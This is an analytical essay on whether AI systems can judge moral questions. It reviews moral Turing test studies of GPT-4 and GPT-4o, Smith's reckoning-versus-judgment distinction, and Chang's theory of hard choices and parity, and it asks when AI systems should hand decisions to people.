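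In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 286 American adults compare pairs of short explanations, one human and one machine-written, of why an act is or isn't wrong. The ten acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers chose the best explanation from those written by 68 students in an introductory philosophy course and paired it with the first answer from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Only seven of the adults suspected that a machine had written any of the passages.

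On average, the participants agreed with GPT-4 on about six pairs in ten and with the students on about four. They also rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, but no more compassionate. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified the right one more than half the time. About 70% said that word choice and length had helped them. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324.

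Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder test than a comparison with first-year students. They compared a later model, GPT-4o, with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be taken with "a grain of salt" because the column's questions are so difficult.

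GPT-4o may have learned from some of the columns it was tested on. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that its style would not reveal which advice it wrote. In a pilot study, business students, online participants and a panel of academics and clergy rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

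The experts chose GPT-4 55.5% of the time, but only 11 took part in this comparison. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, so the pilot can't show whether experts prefer GPT-4.

In the main study, 642 online participants each considered five dilemmas.

| What participants saw | Choices in favour of the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
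| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues attribute the rise from 27% to 47% mainly to the quality of the advice, but acknowledge that the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison, because the answers were identical and only the labels differed. Naming the sources lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

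The study appeared in March 2026 but used advice from a model that was already three years old, so its figures are a poor guide to current models. By 2025, some specialists were persuaded that a model could give good ethical advice. Daniel Sokol, a medical ethicist and barrister, calls ChatGPT "a credible ethics adviser" for doctors in *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025), though he recommends a second opinion from a human on important matters.

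### Why a higher rating does not show a truer verdict

In the one pair of passages that Aharoni and colleagues print in full, the student and GPT-4 both say that robbing a man at gunpoint is wrong. Someone who prefers GPT-4's passage therefore can't be preferring a truer verdict. She may think it gives better reasons, which is relevant to Moor's test, or she may just like the writing. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Meincke and colleagues reduced the difference in style, but they too say that their participants judged the substance and the writing together.

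The same problem can arise when verdicts differ. Suppose two advisers answer 100 dilemmas and disagree on 10, and the worse writer is right about 8 of those 10. If readers choose mostly by prose quality, the better writer will win most of the 100 comparisons even though their advice is worse.

Readers can also be swayed without good reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced participants' judgments about sacrificing one life to save five, whether or not it came with an argument. If an argument adds so little, people's approval is weak evidence that the argument is good.

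Even careful readers judge by the moral opinions they already hold. In a slave-owning society, most readers would probably have rated an adviser poorly for telling a merchant to free his slaves. An experiment like Dillion's in that society would have identified the adviser who best expressed the views of the time.

### What realists and anti-realists could accept as evidence

What would be better evidence depends partly on what a moral verdict is. Moral realists hold that some outcomes are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks. To them, popularity is evidence only if the raters are good at detecting what is better. A machine could pass tests where the answer seems secure, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, by repeating what everybody has written. A realist should be more impressed if it produced new arguments that changed the minds of careful opponents and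 withstood years of criticism. Mathematicians can accept a proof without trusting its author, because they can check each step. Moral arguments are harder to check, since people who follow every step may still reject a premise.

Agreement between a language model and people would be weaker evidence for a realist than it looks, because the model learned from human writing and may be reproducing our mistakes.

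Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think or feel. On one such view, an outcome is better for someone if she would choose it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Ratings are closer to the right kind of evidence on this view, but they should come from the people who have to live with the advice. Meincke's participants only imagined being the person who wrote to the column. In a study suited to this view, researchers would give people advice about their own dilemmas and ask them a year later whether they were glad they had followed it.

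The philosopher J. L. Mackie went further and argued that every claim that something is objectively right or wrong is false. If he is right, the ability version fails, because nobody has the ability it reserves for humans. As with Hume's view, one could still ask whether a machine reasons well from the aims people happen to have.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that plans for artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible, an assumption that still needs examining. The ability version also depends on this assumption, because it credits humans with that expertise.

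Realists and anti-realists can agree on some signs of bad judgment, such as relying on a false claim or giving opposite answers to the same question. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked each of two OpenAI models for advice 1,000 times. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man to his death in front of the trolley.

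| Dilemma | Model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Pull the lever | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Push the man | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Push the man | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Two people who each asked GPT-4o about the lever would have received opposite instructions about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.415 × 0.307). This inconsistency is a fault under any theory of ethics, although saying that the choice is hard may not be. The other model, o1-mini, almost always gave the answer to pull the lever, but it could have been consistently wrong. Both models date from 2024, so later ones may behave differently.

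These results don't show that only humans can judge what is better. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls consistency an uncontroversial requirement, but also says that human judgment tends to be inconsistent. To support the verdict reading, a study would have to show that machines contradict themselves, or get their facts wrong, more often than the people who would otherwise decide. The ratings can't settle whose verdicts are truer, but defenders of the verdict reading still have to explain them. If only humans could give good moral advice, readers would probably notice the difference, and so far they mostly haven't.

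### Reckoning and judgment

The claim that only humans can judge what is better, read as a claim about understanding, could be true even if machines give excellent advice. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the theme of his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is calculation, at which computers excel. Judgment is dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and fits the situation. Smith expects reckoning to change the world, but he sees nothing in AI as currently conceived that comes close to judgment. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thinks more computing power won't remove the obstacle, which is how algorithms engage with the world.

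Smith's definition explains why a correct sentence might not be enough. A clerk who had memorised thousands of rulings might predict what a wise judge would decide without caring whether the defendant is treated justly. If his predictions began to produce cruel sentences, he would not object. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, similarly argues that even if an AI judge accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

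One objection is that we credit other people with judgment based only on what they say and do over time. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends a behavioural test of whether an AI can act morally, and treats passing it as sufficient. If the clerk noticed the cruel sentences, protested, explained what was wrong with them and changed his predictions, it would be odd to insist that he was still only reckoning.

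Smith could reply that behaviour is good evidence of commitment in people because we know that people can care about things, whereas a machine may have learned to produce the same words without caring. That is a fair reason to test machines for longer and in more varied ways than people, but it doesn't show that no test could ever be enough. Smith's claim is limited to AI as people conceived it when he wrote, so it supports a weaker form of the ability version than the "never" that Weizenbaum wanted.

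### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a different argument for human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They hold that in a democracy the people who judge should also be open to judgment. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be tried by a jury herself, which gives her a reason to judge as she would want to be judged. A machine will never stand trial, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

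They offer this as a reason of principle that would hold even if machines did better by every measure of results, so it gives no reason to doubt machines' verdicts. It supports the standing reading and is close to the claim that people are entitled to be judged by their equals.

The legal scholar Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) that role reversal is only a means to more substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end could be restraint in punishing. If the legislators who wrote a machine's sentencing rules could be sentenced by it, they would have much the same reason for restraint as a juror.

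Human judges also fit the ideal imperfectly. A wealthy sixty-year-old judge is subject to the law against burglary but is very unlikely ever to be charged with it. If being subject to the law is enough to give her standing, it may do little to make her imagine herself in the defendant's place. If she must face a real prospect of being tried for the same crime, many human judges lack standing too.

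In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role reversal makes mercy easier. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A program could recommend a lighter sentence than usual, so the dispute is over whether that would be mercy or just a more detailed rule. A defendant who goes home early may not care which it is, unless he wanted forgiveness from another person, which a program can't give.

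### Why people object to machines making moral trade-offs

Many people reject machine judgment in moral matters before seeing any. Aharoni's participants had just preferred GPT-4's reasoning to the students', but they rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at 2.38 out of 5 on average.

Dietvorst and his colleague Daniel Bartels studied the reasons for this resistance. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where they worked, 700 people in one experiment imagined that their health insurer might let an algorithm make certain decisions about customers' plans. The more morally relevant they found a decision, the more they intended to switch to another insurer. People expected an algorithm to maximise some outcome and ignore the trade-offs, whereas they expected a human to consider fairness and honesty and to look at each case separately.

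The researchers also described human decision-makers who maximised benefits relative to costs when choosing which medicines to cover. Participants disliked them for it, but still trusted them more than an algorithm that made the same choices. Participants therefore seem to object to maximising, whoever does it, and also to a machine making the choice.

The objection to maximising rests on the belief that algorithms simply add up costs and benefits. That belief fits a program that ranks patients by cost, but it fits GPT-4o less well, since the model never advised pushing the man off the footbridge, although this would have saved five lives. People's assumption that every algorithm works this way is not evidence about what language models can do.

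The objection to the machine itself is harder to classify because it can be about the machine's understanding or its standing. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that people are reluctant to entrust moral decisions to a system they believe can't fully think or feel. Their reluctance rests on a belief about its understanding. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that people don't treat AI as a true moral agent and shift the blame for its wrongs to its designers. Someone who objects because she wants a decision-maker she can blame is raising a question of standing.

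Seeing good advice from an AI should change a belief that its advice is poor, but it need not change a preference for a human adviser. In Meincke's study, participants who saw GPT-4's answers were much more favourable to it than those who didn't, so part of the resistance seems to be a belief about quality. It is unclear how large that part is, because the question also changed. The AI lost seven points because of a label, even though the text was the same. That loss could reflect a preference for a human source, or a suspicion that an AI's advice has flaws the reader can't see.

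On the argument from self-government, such a preference deserves weight, but it doesn't prove that machines can't judge. Dietvorst advises organizations to consider giving a human the final say on clearly moral decisions, so that they can use the algorithm's better predictions while making the decision feel more acceptable. This advice is about what customers will tolerate, and it would apply even if the algorithm judged as well as the human.

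## Hard choices, in which neither option is better

When an organization gives a person the final say, it usually assumes that one option is better and that a person or machine could work out which. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang thinks this assumption is often false. In some choices, she argues, neither option is better and the two are not equally good either, so even a machine with complete knowledge would have no right answer to find. If she is right, people would have a role in these decisions that doesn't depend on judging better than machines.

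### The small-improvement argument

Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) defines a choice as hard when one option is better in some respects, the other is better in other respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Her main example is a choice between law and philosophy. Suppose Ana can earn $90,000 a year as a lawyer or $60,000 as a philosophy lecturer. Law offers her financial security, and philosophy offers intellectual excitement. After thinking it over, she judges that neither career would be better for her.

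The careers are not equally good either. Suppose the law firm raises its offer to $91,000. The law job is now better than it was, but Ana still doesn't think it is better than philosophy. If the two jobs had been equally good, the raise would have made the law job better than philosophy, just as an extra gram tips a balanced pair of scales.

In the argument below, A is the original law job, A+ is the law job with the raise, and B is the philosophy job.

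1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good.

Every step has to use the same standard, here how good the career would be for Ana. Chang calls the remaining relation parity. Two options on a par can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equally good. Laitinen and Sahlgren note in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that a big enough change can still settle the choice, so Ana might well choose law for $900,000.

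Parity is not transitive. The original law job is on a par with philosophy, and philosophy is on a par with the better-paid law job, but the two law jobs are not on a par with each other, because the better-paid one is plainly better.

### Ignorance, incomparability and vagueness

A simpler explanation is that Ana doesn't know enough. Law might be better for her, and $1,000 might be too little to outweigh her uncertainty. Chang responds with choices where the chooser is the authority, such as whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to you right now. You can taste both and find neither tastier, then add whipped cream to the pie and still find neither tastier. It is hard to see what fact about your taste you could be missing.

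That reply works well for desserts, but Ana can't judge with the same authority how thirty years in a law firm would suit her. Chang argues that people can be confident enough for practical purposes that neither career is better, and that once we accept parity in some cases, we can extend it to others. This extension is the weaker part of her argument. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, reports that most philosophers in the field don't think ignorance fully explains hard choices, though a minority do.

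Perhaps the two careers can't be compared at all. Chang's counterexample, which Laitinen and Sahlgren retell, concerns creativity. It may seem impossible to compare Michelangelo with Mozart, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than an imaginary, terrible composer called Talentlessi, so we can compare sculptors with composers. Someone could still insist that the comparison fails when the two artists are close. Chang also argues that people choose careers for reasons, whereas between options that can't be compared they could only pick without any. (Lacking a common unit is a different matter. Nobody can measure love and television on one scale, but most people can say which matters more.)

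The most serious rival is the philosopher John Broome's account, which treats hard choices as cases of vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren give his example of a row of churches, ordered from most to least impressive and compared one by one with Stonehenge. The first churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and the last are less so. The churches in between form a zone where it is indeterminate which is more impressive, much as it is indeterminate whether some people are tall. If we slightly improve a church in the middle of the zone, it stays in the zone. Vagueness therefore explains why the raise doesn't settle Ana's choice, without a fourth relation.

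Chang replies that vagueness would make the choice too easy. If "better career" were merely vague, Ana could settle the choice by sharpening its meaning either way. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang extends this point to machines. She writes that choosing under uncertainty is like picking between two black boxes, so a coin flip is permissible. She also allows a coin flip when the options are incomparable or vague. But in a hard choice, she says, a coin flip is never "intrinsically permissible", meaning that how the options compare never justifies it, although an outside reason such as saving time might.

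Wang disagrees. A coin flip seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. It seems fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if neither is better and a small discount on one wouldn't settle the choice. This suggests that the high stakes make the coin flip seem wrong in the student's case. A follower of Broome can agree, since people also refuse to toss coins over important but vague questions. For example, a hospital wouldn't toss a coin to decide whether a borderline patient counts as dead.

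The small-improvement argument thus gives good reason to doubt that every pair of options can be ranked or tied, but much weaker reason to prefer parity to vagueness. A program facing a pair that can't be clearly ranked or tied needs a person to choose only if Chang is right that the options are on a par. If Broome is right that the comparison is vague, the program may be allowed to pick either option.

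### Commitment

Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from outside the will, such as the fact that law pays well, from will-based reasons, which a person creates by committing to some feature of an option. A person can create will-based reasons when the given reasons are on a par. If Ana commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she gains a new reason to choose it, and philosophy may become the career she has most reason to pursue. Somebody else with the same two offers could commit to financial security and have most reason to choose law, and neither of them would be making a mistake.

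On this view, there was no fact about which career was better for Ana until she committed to one. An adviser who had told her beforehand that philosophy was better would have been wrong, even if she chose it the next day. This differs from the claim that machines cannot judge what is better, because it applies equally to human advisers.

A commitment differs from a promise in that nobody else has to accept it, and Ana can withdraw it the next moment if she can no longer stand behind it. But can she create a reason that she can cancel at will? Chang thinks that without this power people would only obey reasons that come from elsewhere. Chang also limits the power, since given reasons still rule out committing to murder. A follower of Hume would say more simply that Ana came to want one thing more than another, in which case a machine with detailed information about her might have predicted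 it.

### Why a single score forces a ranking

Many programs choose by giving each option a score and taking the highest. Let $U$ be any rule that assigns one number to each option. Two numbers can be related in only three ways, so $U(A)$ is greater than, less than or equal to $U(B)$. The nearest the program can come to parity is a tie, $U(A)=U(B)$. But the law job with the raise must score higher than the one without it, so

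$$U(A^+) > U(A) = U(B).$$

The program now ranks the better-paid law job above philosophy, which is what Ana denied. No choice of scores avoids this.

Some programs keep the goals separate and list every option for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Economists call such options Pareto optimal. Both careers would be on the list, since one pays more and the other is more interesting. Wang points out that this doesn't identify hard choices either, because preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on the list. Equally good options can be on it too.

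Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they aren't equal, a category that includes Chang's parity. He argues that current AI agents can't identify such options because they choose by optimising. He calls this the Identification Problem and describes several ways it could do harm. For example, experts might all agree that no exact exchange rate between fairness and efficiency is correct, while the program applies one anyway. Training on people's choices won't correct this, because the record of someone's booking for Lisbon looks the same whether they preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by deliberating.

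### Several scores instead of one

Wang sketches a remedy in which a program contains several scoring rules with slightly different weights and treats a choice as hard when the rules rank the options differently. Suppose law scores 8 for money and 4 for how interesting it is, while philosophy scores 4 and 8. If one rule gives money 45% of the weight and the other gives it 55%, the first favors philosophy and the second favors law, so the program treats the choice as hard.

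| Option | Money at 45% | Money at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 6.20 | 5.80 |
| Law | 5.80 | 6.20 |
| Law with a small raise (money 8.2) | 5.89 | 6.31 |
| Law with a large raise (money 9) | 6.25 | 6.75 |

The two rules rank law and philosophy differently, and still do after the small raise, though the raise counts as an improvement under both. After the large raise, both rank law higher. The program therefore passes the small-improvement test using only ordinary arithmetic. Wang hasn't built such a system and presents it as a conceptual exploration.

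The sketch doesn't show that parity is real, since the disagreement could just as well represent vagueness. Someone also has to choose the range of weights. If the range ran from 49% to 51%, the small raise would make both rules rank law higher, and the choice would no longer count as hard.

### Handing hard choices to people

Chang proposes that a machine should recognize hard choices and, in a line Wang quotes, "halt its processing and await human input". It would decide the easier cases itself. She thinks that attempts to restrict machines to giving advice will fail.

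*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and a group of engineers are building simplified versions. In recruitment, the system would detect when two candidates were on a par and call in the hiring committee. The committee would say which values mattered most, and its answer would shape both that decision and the algorithm's later ones. The team is also developing an app that uses a language model to help people work through their own hard choices and identify possible commitments.

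Deciding the cases in which neither candidate is better is a more clearly defined job than checking every recommendation for mistakes. The committee doesn't need to predict better than the program, so the evidence that people override the wrong recommendations is mostly irrelevant. But the program has to send the committee the right cases. If it confidently ranks one candidate above another when the two are on a par, the committee may never look at them.

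Wang doesn't think human review is a sufficient remedy. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey about how to share risk among road users, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Human review suits infrequent choices that can wait, such as a hiring decision that a committee can discuss next week. It is less suited to emergency departments, where a decision often can't wait ten minutes.

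### Goodman's hard limit

Chang hopes that engineers can redesign AI to make room for parity. But Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve", however far the technology advances. Goodman reasons that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number, and that options on a par don't fit on such a scale.

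One objection to the "cannot" is that engineers could train a program to label pairs of options "first better", "second better", "equal" or "on a par", and score it by its share of correct labels. That single number would measure how well the program performs the task without ranking the options. Wang accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that anyone could collect the data, because few people can reliably tell parity from indifference or uncertainty. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that parity would have to be recorded pair by pair. A list of 1,000 candidates contains 499,500 pairs.

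Wang calls the second difficulty the Resolution Problem. An agent that recognizes a hard choice hasn't yet resolved it. To resolve it rather than just pick an option, the agent must change what it is trying to achieve, as Ana does when she commits. Some programs can modify their own objectives to a limited extent, but only under rules that people wrote for human purposes. Wang claims this only about present technology. He also has much the same worry as Moor about letting machines change their goals.

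Goodman's example is how to define fairness in a hiring program. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women who apply hold the licence the job requires. A program that selects only those 80 treats qualified men and women alike, but it selects men at a higher rate. To equalize the rates, it would have to reject licensed men or accept unlicensed women. Goodman thinks conflicts like this show that definitions of fairness are on a par, and concludes that only people can commit to one.

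But a conflict between two standards doesn't show that they are on a par. If the licence is for flying passenger aircraft, treating qualified applicants alike is surely the better standard for choosing whom to hire. Goodman would have to show, case by case, that neither standard is better for the purpose and that a small improvement in one wouldn't make it the better one.

### Bail, triage and lending

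Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, says that in many choices between government policies, the options are on a par. This is a philosopher's judgement, and it would be hard to replace with a count because the number of hard choices depends on the standard of comparison. A bank that cares only about profit can compare its loans in money, so parity hardly arises, but it could arise if the bank also wants to help a poor district. In triage, giving the last ventilator to the patient more likely to survive is an easy choice if the only aim is to save lives. It may be a hard choice if age also matters and the other patient is much younger.

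The two judges in the earlier bail example disagreed about whether a crime was twice or five times as bad as a detention. Suppose a legislature decides that any ratio from two to five is reasonable. A program that applied the whole range would recommend release below a 20% risk, recommend detention above 50%, and send every defendant in between to a judge. If the range ran only from three to four, the judge would decide only the cases with risks between 25% and 33%. The number of hard choices depends largely on how wide a range the legislators accept. A range may also reflect disagreement, in which each legislator thinks the others are wrong, and the program couldn't distinguish this from parity.

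People could make many of these choices once, before any case arrives. Wang describes a study of American liver transplants by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients fairer access but increases transport time and the risk to the organ. The researchers eliminated the rules that did worse on every measure and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, an algorithm can rank the patients for each liver by itself. Here, parity supports having people choose the rule, but not having them review each ranking.

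### Committing on another person's behalf

Chang's examples are mostly choices about one's own life. Ana helps to make herself a certain kind of person by choosing philosophy, and she is the one who has to live on the salary. But a judge who commits to public safety sends somebody else to jail, and the defendant has no obvious reason to care whether the judge becomes the author of her own life.

Suppose 100 defendants are alike in every respect that matters, and release and detention are on a par for each of them. Half of the judges commit to liberty and half to safety. If the judges hear equal numbers of cases, 50 defendants are released and 50 are detained. Flipping a coin for each defendant would produce about the same result, and every defendant would know that he had the same chance. The judges, unlike a coin, can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons come from their own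 commitments, and a judge with the other commitment would give an identical defendant the opposite reasons.

A court could avoid this by making one commitment for all its judges. Laitinen and Sahlgren explain why the right body has to make it. Only a meeting can make its own decision, and a designer who builds a preference into a machine may be using power without authority, like someone who builds a faulty voting machine. The argument from self-government implies that the public or its representatives should make the commitment behind a bail rule. In medicine, the patient should often make it. If she must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, the program should ask her rather than the doctor who reviews its advice.

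Some people may be glad to leave such choices to a machine. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that it is sometimes welcome when nobody is responsible for what a machine does. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients might reasonably prefer a lottery to living with the choice for the rest of her life. On Chang's view, she would need an outside reason to use the lottery. That reason might be to spare her the burden or to treat both patients equally.

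### Commitment and drift

Chang says that people can also drift instead of committing, which means choosing an option without standing behind any of its features, perhaps because it is the easiest or would please their parents. She thinks law schools are full of drifters. Drifting is still rational on her account, because neither option goes against the person's given reasons. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, she adds only that drifting "would be a shame".

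This concession weakens the case for handing hard choices to people. If a tired caseworker receives a flagged case and takes the option at the top of the screen, she has drifted, and she has added no reason the program lacked. It is also hard to see why she should be allowed to drift if a machine is not allowed to toss a coin. Chang can say that a drifter at least chooses one option intentionally, but that difference is very small for the job seeker whose case it is.

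Goodman takes drifting more seriously, citing Hannah Arendt's condemnation of people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. He also cites evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, so they may rank two things differently when choosing between them than when pricing each one. Goodman regards this inconsistency as a mark of agency, but it might equally show that people drift towards whatever the question makes prominent. In one study cited in his notes, choosing changed even infants' later preferences, and the infants presumably weren't committing to anything.

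None of these works measures how often people commit. An organization that adopts Chang's proposal could at least ask its reviewers to record what they stood for in each flagged case. It could also check whether their choices change when the options appear in a different order.

### Carrying out commitments already made

Once Ana has committed to intellectual excitement, a program could search for jobs that offer it and rank them. She has supplied the missing reason, and the program only has to apply it. A bail program works the same way when a legislature has chosen its cut-off.

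Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that a user's commitments will cover every hard choice. Suppose a user tells a delivery robot to prefer quiet streets to short routes when the two are on a par. The next day the robot finds a route slightly shorter than any she considered. It can't tell from her instruction whether she would still choose the quiet street, so settling one hard choice has led to another. She could have settled every such case by giving an exact exchange rate between noise and distance, but she would then have committed to far more than she had thought about. The robot could also call her, but that would make it less autonomous. Other people use those streets too, so she may not be entitled to decide alone.

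Commitments also go out of date. If Ana withdraws hers on Monday, a program that still follows it on Tuesday is no longer acting on her values. The program could ask her regularly or try to predict her answer. According to Cheng (2025), in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepts that machines may be able to predict how people would commit, but maintains that a machine's values will drift apart from a person's unless the person actually commits.

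In the Cherwell interview, she compares this to letting one's parents choose. They may pick a good career, even the one their daughter would have chosen, but she has not made it hers. That is a persuasive reason for Ana to choose her own career, but a much weaker reason for a judge to choose between liberty and safety for a stranger, because the decision shapes the stranger's life rather than the judge's.
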